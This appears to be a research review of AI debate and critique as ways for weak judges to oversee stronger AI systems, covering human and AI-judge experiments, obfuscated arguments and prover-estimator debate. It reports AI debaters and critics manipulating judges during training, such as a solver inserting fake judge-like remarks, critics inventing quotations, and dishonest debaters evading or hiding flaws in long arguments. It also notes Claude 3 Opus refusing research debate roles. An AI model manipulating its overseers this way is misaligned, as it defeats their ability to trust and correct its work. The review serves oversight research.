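When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was apparently bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

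AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) again had judges answer questions about a story they could not read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps a judge who can see everything the debaters see. They used AI models as judges and Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters, on nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, so a judge was at a disadvantage only if it was worse than the debaters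 at working out the answer. The ninth set used images. The table compares how judges did after a debate with how they did answering the same questions alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

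In the first group of questions, every judge did best when given the article, so debate made up for only part of what the judge was missing. For the second group, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma may be too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 has no disadvantage to overcome. Debate gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 little or no benefit.

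Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%, even on questions the judge could have answered alone. If a judge scored 70% unaided, 60% with a consultant and 68% with a debate, debate would beat consultancy by eight points but still leave the judge two points less accurate than with no help.

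Results were more encouraging in a variation closer to real use, where the AI argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Judges who heard only a consultant were about as easily convinced of wrong answers as of right ones. Judges who also heard an opponent were much better at rejecting wrong answers and a little worse at accepting right ones.

AI judges may be poor stand-ins for people who lack a concept, though, because the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably covers most of the ideas in these questions. When such a model fails, it may lack the skill to apply the ideas rather than the ideas themselves.

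### People who could not program

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which a New York University team tried to create a much wider gap by using five judges with no programming experience. The judges saw a short function (a piece of code that turns an input into an output), an input, and two possible outputs. They had to decide which output the function would produce, with help from two AI debaters or one AI consultant. They could see all of the code and use a search engine.

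| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | easier | harder |
| Correct verdicts in debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Average searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The judges did better without a second debater, but the samples were tiny, and both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. The team also concluded that the setting was not a valid test of debate. The team wanted to imitate an AI that understands something its overseer doesn't and can exploit this. Such an AI should often fool the judge when it is the only adviser, but the judges got only one of the 20 consultancies wrong.

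The models had trouble lying. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the correct answer. It switched sides less often on harder questions, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on those.

Judges often won by catching clumsy lies. One consultant had to defend the claim that the text "Hello world" contains a sentence starting with "I". Under repeated questioning, it resorted to talking about the function's abstract and metaphorical logic. Another consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. A person can reject such arguments without learning anything about programming, and a better liar wouldn't make them. One judge, who admitted to not being very confident, believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question, which a liar can also do.

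The way the judges searched may be the best evidence here about missing concepts. They had the code, a precise question and a search engine, but they seldom searched, and several times they typed in only the name of a variable. Programmers make up variable names, so looking one up is usually pointless, whereas looking up one of the language's own commands would lead to its definition. The judges didn't realise this, so they didn't know which word to look up.

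The New York team points out that a skilled dishonest debater could invent its own account of how the programming language works and stick to it. The judge would find no contradiction in the debate and would need an outside source to expose the lie. One reader of the write-up suggested asking both AIs what to search for. That seems worth trying because an honest debater could supply the right term, though a dishonest one would supply terms as well.

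### Checking the wrong thing

An experiment with AI judges shows that checking the wrong things can harm oversight. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented worlds. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of these worlds but could ask another model a few yes-or-no questions about them.

A small judge (Llama 3 8B) sided with the dishonest debater in 18.6% of debates without any checks and in 26.1% with two checks. In about 80% of the cases where checking turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the judge had picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater to check. The other model confirmed the statement, and the judge then trusted the rest of that debater's case.

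When a larger judge, the same model as the debaters, was given two checks, its rate of wrong verdicts rose from 1.9% to 9.4%. The cause was mostly different this time, because the model answering the questions had wrongly rejected true statements. With 20 checks, the judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

A person could make the small judge's mistake too. If one debater tells the practice owner that her application encrypts passwords, she can look this up, find that it's true, and feel reassured about the patient notes. Several of the judges here knew little, so they might have done better with no checks than with two, but a person who understood which claims mattered would presumably benefit from both checks.

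### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of ordinary ignorance, with 507 participants. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms made from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Participants picked the more plausible of two statements, one true and one false, and picked again after a debate or a consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of each group started with a false general belief about the topic.

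| How people decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Alone, with a debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| By majority vote, with a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| By a vote weighted by confidence, with a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains for individual judges on the debated question and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant. This is the best evidence so far that debate can help people with subjects they don't know, but the effect is modest. Guessing would score 50%, and a score of 57.6% still means that more than 40% of verdicts were wrong.

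Some of the rise may not be due to debate. The group that read debates started almost nine points below chance. If some of its members were guessing, a second round of guesses would tend to bring the group back towards 50%. The final gap of about nine points between the debate and consultancy groups could also easily have arisen by chance, since the percentages imply that each group had only 80 to 90 people.

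The third row of the table could have shown whether debate teaches a concept. Suppose a judge reads a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and picks the statement that the government restricted an existing market. She may have picked it only because she found that side more convincing. But if she has understood that supersonic airliners really flew, she should also do better on a question about an accident in 2000 that involved a supersonic airliner on a commercial flight.

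The data from Carro and colleagues don't establish that the benefit transfers to such related questions, though they report that it appears to. The 58.4% score is not significantly above chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). They also note that people scored about the same on related questions as on the debated ones, but the uncertainty about that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so transfer could be complete or nearly absent.

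The judges could partly tell when they were likely to be wrong. Those who had read a debate on the question they answered were correct in 61.3% of their verdicts, and in 74.0% of the verdicts they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could therefore accept only confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist. This wouldn't help with a fault that nobody had mentioned, because the overseer would have no verdict on it to be unsure about.

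Voting helped more than discussion. In groups that talked after the debate, 63.0% of individual judgements were correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If enough people notice the decisive point, a vote lets them outweigh those who missed it, but it can't produce an idea that none of the voters has.

Weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain. When the judges were given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79% (not quite significant), and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Most of these models probably knew many of the answers already. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when it has to change an existing belief.

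The materials also call for some caution. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists verified them. The questions were hard because the subjects were obscure, and they didn't require long chains of reasoning.

### Strong opinions and impressive language

Judges can also have the necessary concepts and already hold a firm opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the mainstream scientific view and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant and had reference material to cite.

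Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it, and 60.0% of the time after a consultancy, down slightly from 61.4%. Debate helped mostly by keeping judges with mainstream views from giving up correct answers, which they did in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges were right 69.0% of the time after a debate and 64.3% after a consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

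These judges all knew what a mask or a vaccine was, so the experiments tested whether an opponent could counter a one-sided argument. The opponents did this quite well.

Style can also influence judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, while the facts of the case stayed the same. These techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

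The estimate for jargon alone was 7.2 points, but none of the techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so other debates might have had less effect. On the other hand, readers of a detective story can usually tell jargon from evidence, which the practice owner would find harder because "row-level rule" also sounds like jargon to her.

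### Training with debate

In all of these experiments with people, the AI debaters were already-trained models following instructions. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and training could make debaters much better at telling the truth or at fooling the judge. An AI that learns from a judge's verdicts may discover arguments that win without being right. This would be an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting errors in how it is scored.

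In early experiments, the debaters argued about stories that the judges could not read. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate against itself and found that judges became more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training on competition-style mathematics problems, without hiding any information from the judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The baseline used the same judge without a critic.

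Without a critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up.

At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap, though this was only two percentage points. The stability is probably more valuable than this gain, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

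The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting the critic to 150 words, but acknowledge that this leaves less room to explain a subtle error. A judge who lacks the relevant concept might need that explanation.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to short replies. The critic then began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the normal judge, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

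In another test, they separated the critic's ability to recognize the truth from its ability to convince the judge. When they rewarded the critic for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly. This may be partly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. But the result is a problem for any plan that relies on a more knowledgeable AI to inform the overseer, since the AI may know what is wrong and still fail to convey it.

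Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, also used mathematics problems and a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate during training, and debate did better than training without a critic. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge by condemning solutions in harsh, emotional language, sometimes after agreeing with them. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The main results come from a single random seed, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

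Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to each coding question and keeping the one the judge preferred. This made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed the effect, but the experiment used only ten questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

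Judges who always make the same mistake are the most worrying case. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries with varied members might reduce this risk. A judge who lacks a concept is likely to make systematic errors, because they will undervalue the same kind of argument every time. Training would then leave faults of that kind in place, as Bowkis and colleagues argue it does when people review the work.

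Carro and colleagues' AI panels give some support to the idea of varied juries. When seven judges based on different models and personas discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. It isn't clear whether the variety of models or of personas explains the better result.

The mathematics experiments are a poor guide to cases where the judge lacks the needed concepts. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own, and when the critic objected to a step, the judge could often work through that step without help. The practice owner has no comparable way to assess what a critic tells her about a database.

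### Two stated answers and an unnamed fault

The New York pilots and the study of unfamiliar science come closest to testing a concept gap, because their judges lacked knowledge of the subject, not just access to a text. But even these judges started with a question and two answers, so someone who understood the subject had already decided what they should think about.

The equivalent for the physiotherapy application would be to ask the owner whether one patient can read another patient's notes, and have one debater argue yes and the other no. The question already contains most of the idea she was missing. She would be right half the time by guessing and could do better by spotting a contradiction in one side's argument, as the non-programmers did.

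When the owner decides whether to publish the application, nobody has written that question for her, so she would more likely ask the debaters whether the application is ready. An honest debater could still bring up the missing row rule, which is the main reason to hope that debate can help with a concept gap. But the owner would have to recognize that this point matters more than everything the other debater says about encrypted passwords, daily backups and successful logins. The experiments with human judges didn't test whether judges can do this, because they gave the judges specific claims or answers to compare. In the mathematics experiments, the critic could raise any fault, but the judge was an AI with considerable knowledge of mathematics.

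A real product can also have several faults or none, whereas each of these questions has exactly one right answer. Suppose someone lists ten possible faults for the owner and arranges a separate debate about each. If she is right 80% of the time, like the non-programmers, and her errors are independent, she has about an 11% chance of judging all ten debates correctly.

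## Why can an honest debater fail to show where the flaw is?

The honest debater in the physiotherapy example can at least point out the flaw, that the table has no row rule. The problem is worse when the honest debater knows that the opponent's conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake in the argument. Researchers found how easily this happens while trying to make debate work on physics puzzles.

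### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that the team also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read, but settled on physics partly because it forces the judge to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. These debates therefore come closer to a concept gap than most later experiments do.

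In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), the team wanted judges who could think carefully but didn't know physics. It accepted people who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong. It aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early free-text debates fell well short of this, even when very able judges spent about an hour on them.

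Much of the early trouble was evasion. When an opponent asked what would happen if the ice had an uneven density, one dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. In response, the team had debaters state a few short claims and then spend the next round on one disputed claim. But it is hard to define a physical concept in 250 characters for someone who has never encountered it, and dishonest debaters later claimed to have meant whatever suited them.

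Cross-examination dealt with this fairly well. A debater could question a copy of the opponent as it was just after the disputed statement, with no knowledge of the later debate. If the copy's answer contradicted what the opponent said later, the judge could see the contradiction. Developers can copy an AI this way. When the debaters were people, the team approximated a copy by using a teammate who had read only the early part of the debate.

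### An argument that neither side can fault

These rules help only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is and needs to stop the opponent from evading it. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument in which almost every step was right but the conclusion was wrong. In these obfuscated arguments, both debaters knew there must be a mistake, but neither could locate it.

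The honest debater can only say that each step of such an argument has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one of them must be. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, she will accept obfuscated ones. But if she rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it contains a mistake, a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

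Checking a few steps at random doesn't help her much either. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps.

| Faulty steps | Chance that ten random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 900 |
| 10 | 10% | 205 |
| 100 | 65% | 22 |

If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one faulty step, ten checks that find nothing raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 50.3%. If the two possibilities are instead that it is sound or has 100 faulty steps, the same checks raise the probability to 74%.

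A judge can check an argument if it is short, or if its conclusion could be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. A judge with the resources to check all 1,000 steps of a long argument wouldn't need the debate.

The researchers say they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Their evidence is worked examples and their own assessment of them, so it is hard to say how often the arguments would fool judges. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the mistakes, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

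### How a short reason becomes a long one

A physicist can settle the ice cube question in two sentences. A floating ice cube pushes aside its own weight of water, and it melts into that same weight of water, since the air in the bubble weighs next to nothing. So the water level stays the same, with or without the bubble.

This convinces only someone who accepts the principle about floating objects. If the judge doesn't, the debater has to derive it, perhaps from the pressure of the water on each part of the ice. One honest argument about icebergs already had more than 20 steps when only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough for the judge to assess. In another argument, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between near certainty and 96%. Barnes and Christiano say that judges often had to be at least 99% confident in such claims to side with the honest debater,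 which is difficult for a layperson.

The expert's reason was short because she had the concept. She didn't reach her answer through the long version, so it may also be unfamiliar to her, and her skill at physics may not help her find a mistake in it. She may trust the concept partly because it has worked on hundreds of earlier problems, and she can't pass that experience on to a judge in a debate.

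A concept can also help an expert find the mistake. One example is the block that falls onto a spring, from the sorting study by Chi and colleagues. Without using conservation of energy, one could calculate the block's new speed and position in each of 1,000 short intervals. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check one interval, but an error in any of them can make the result wrong.

A physicist would see that the final answer was wrong because it disagreed with her energy calculation. She could then calculate the energy after interval 500. If it was still right, the mistake would be in a later interval; if not, it would be in the first 500. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 intervals to one, which the judge could check without knowing what energy is. Debate works here as its inventors hoped because energy has a known correct value after every interval. In an obfuscated argument, the expert can use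 her concept to tell that the conclusion is wrong, but not which half of the argument contains the mistake.

### A number whose factors nobody knows

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater can prove that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. One simple test uses the fact that if n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. Better tests use related ideas and give an answer quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

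The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater could tell which only by making progress toward factoring the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, say into 1,000 parts, and claim that each part contains no factor. Nearly all of these claims will be true, so if the judge checks one, she will almost certainly find it true.

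Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048. The record is a number of 896 bits (binary digits). Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September 2026 with Claude's help.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is extremely hard, but finding a mistake in the proof behind the test would be comparatively easy. The dishonest debater's failure to find one would be evidence that the proof is correct. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike, and the honest debater had no such explanation.

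### Making the other side find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest debater no longer has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover (Alice), answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator (Bob), only states probabilities.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob agrees with her.
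2. Alice breaks the claim under discussion into a few subclaims and says whether Bob's estimate for that claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for how they might be true or false together. If these imply a different probability for the claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains points if she named the right direction and loses points if she named the wrong one.
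4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
5. In the last round, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's estimate was off and whether she named the right direction.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true. One is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob says that exactly one of the ten is false, so the conclusion is certainly false and each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 3. If she then picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low and sends it to the human judge, she will gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob hasn't found the mistake.

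If Alice knew which subclaim was false, she could gain an advantage by picking a true one every time. The proof addresses this by letting Bob use all of Alice's abilities and do some extra computation. The bound on that extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3k), where k is the number of subclaims per round, so the amount is modest only if Alice uses few subclaims. With ten, the factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the right answers, so in practice developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

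### Which sound arguments these rules reject

But these rules also let a dishonest Bob use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true. Bob again insists that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, the judge finds it true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion.

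Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice wins requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. When all ten subclaims must hold, ρ is 10, because an error of 10% in each is enough to overturn the conclusion. When 1,000 subclaims must all hold, ρ is 1,000.

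An argument that rests on a majority is much more stable. If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, the majority disappears only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. Checking one of the 60 at random would then find a bad study at least a quarter of the time, and ρ is 4. Ten random checks would find at least one about 96% of the time.

If Alice can give a stable argument made of subclaims she knows how to answer, the theorem guarantees that she wins whatever Bob does. If she lies, a suitable Bob can hold down her average reward even when her argument is unstable. The rules therefore err on the side of rejecting good arguments. This is an average over many questions, meant to give the AI a reason to be honest in training, and it doesn't ensure that the verdict in any one debate is right. (The first version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability, which a revision in July 2026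 corrected.)

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for other researchers. She was impressed by the technical work but unconvinced that it should change minds about obfuscated arguments. She argued that the new rules don't solve her original examples. Judges could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was accepting sound arguments that look the same. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that the experiments since then had been too weak to detect the problem, so the mostly encouraging results with AI debaters provide little evidence about it.

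This objection matters for the physiotherapy practice because the claim that its application is safe is false if even one table lacks the right rule. Many safety claims have this form, and there may be no honest way to turn them into a majority vote.

As with Goldman's agreeing experts, more evidence helps only if it is independent, which is hard to establish. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a note by a self-taught student, works out what happens if the pieces of evidence share a blind spot. Suppose there are nine pieces, each wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time if the errors are independent, but 10% of the time if all nine go wrong together. Checking the pieces one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, since each is wrong 10% of the time either way.

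*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that better rules alone can't remove the stability requirement. In the paper's simpler version of debate, Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. If ρ is at most 4 and the argument is five levels deep, each run has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching a wrong answer. About 3,000 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch it 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 90 subclaims, checking everything would take almost six billion judgements.

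They also prove that no rules can do fundamentally better if human judgement can be used only by asking questions and receiving answers. If all 90 subclaims must hold at every level, ρ is 90, and the work required is again in the billions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, does without a second debater, but it too needs either an argument that still holds when a small share of judgements are wrong, or judgements with a special mathematical structure that human judgements are unlikely to have.

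### Twenty questions for a million bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result about how little the judge has to read. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, across the problem and the debate, that a judge must look at to be sure of the right verdict.

Alice writes out an entire calculation, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge looks up that step and checks whether its result follows from its two inputs. In a calculation of 1,000 steps, identifying the step takes ten bits, and reading its result and inputs takes three more. The paper puts the total at only about 20 bits for a calculation with a million-bit input, and shows that a judge can't use many fewer if every bit of that input can affect the answer. Most of these bits only tell the judge where to look, so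 she makes just one real judgement.

Thirteen bits is tiny compared with the 900 random checks in the table. The difference arises because the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob could factor RSA-2048 and always knows where the mistake is. Obfuscated arguments are a problem because real debaters can't do this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power among their open questions.

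### The person who settles the last step

In the query result, the last step is a piece of logic that a judge can look up in a table. Prover-estimator debate and the version by Li and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, the mathematical term for something that answers any question put to it. The right answer to the whole question then depends on the oracle's answers about the smallest claims. The human judge can't be wrong about these claims, because the theory defines the truth by her answers.

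Suppose a debate about the physiotherapy application ends with the claim that a logged-in patient can fetch only his own rows. The owner thinks a login ensures this, so she accepts the claim. The theorem still holds, but it now guarantees that the debaters will learn to call the application safe. An honest debater who calls it unsafe loses, and with enough training would learn to stop saying so.

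When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what happens if people make systematic mistakes of this kind, Irving called it a big issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. It lists good human input and avoiding obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

The debaters could instead keep breaking the claim down until it uses only ideas the owner already has. But this is how the two-sentence answer about the ice cube became a long chain, and the longer the chain, the harder it is for an honest debater to find a mistake in it. The owner is lucky that her question has a shortcut, the demonstration with two test patients, which she can judge without following any chain.

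## Do AI critics direct non-experts to the right place?

The practice owner would never think of logging in as one test patient and opening another's notes, but an AI critic could suggest it. There is fairly good evidence that critics help people who already know what kinds of fault to expect, but there is less evidence about people who don't, and it is less encouraging.

### Early successes

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), people answered hard questions while talking to an unreliable chatbot. Some were exam questions on many subjects, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. With the chatbot's help, people got more questions right than they or the chatbot did alone.

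After re-examining the transcripts, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) doubt that the gain on the exam questions came mainly from catching the chatbot's mistakes. People who ended up with the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one, and participants did best when they sent none. Many may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest.

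That strategy works surprisingly well. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the chatbot gets 70% right whether or not the person knows them. Together they get 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, although the person hasn't assessed any answer she couldn't have given herself. The advantage disappears once the chatbot knows everything she knows. (Hard questions may also just take longer to discuss, and Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the stories.)

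Two studies at OpenAI tested critics more directly. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that someone had written to mislead. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise.

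*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) did the same for computer code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, presumably because a programmer who doubts a reported bug can check that line of code. The practice owner would not be able to tell an invented bug from a real one.

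### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the most detailed picture of when a critic helps. A strong AI model wrote a solution to a problem. Another copy of the model then decided for itself whether the solution was right and gave its reasons to a weaker model, which acted as judge. The problems were programming-contest tasks and grid-based logic puzzles, so software could check the verdicts. In the baseline, the judge heard only the first model defending its own solution. This is fairer than the usual consultancy baseline because nobody told the model to defend an answer it believed was wrong.

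The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 41 out of 100 because it never catches a wrong solution.

The last two columns of the table cover only correct verdicts and show how often the judge had worked something out for itself first.

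| Critic and judge | Problems | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 59% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
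| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. With simpler instructions, the judge did better without a critic, so the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right solutions as it did without a critic.

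Letting the two models reply to each other after the first critique didn't measurably change the judge's score, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. On the code problems, a second adviser who also defended the solution didn't help the judge as much as a critic did.

The successful pairs met two conditions. First, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairs, it had practically no advantage. Second, the judge checked what the critic said. The judges in the last two pairs tended to summarise the criticism as if it were a witness's testimony, and they checked less themselves than when there was no critic.

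It is hard to separate these conditions with only five pairs. Each pair met either all of them or none, and the pairs that met them were also the most capable.

### One objection the judge checked and one it didn't

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes two of the cases. In one, the program had to build a tree, a set of points that branch out from a root. Each point's count includes itself and every point below it, and the counts had to add up to a given total. The solution rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of points, n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other point is attached directly to the root. With three points, the root's count is three and the other two counts are one each, so the total can't be less than five.

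Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, found the outputs correct, and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying three points with a total of three. The judge then derived the minimum itself, traced the program on that input, and rejected the solution.

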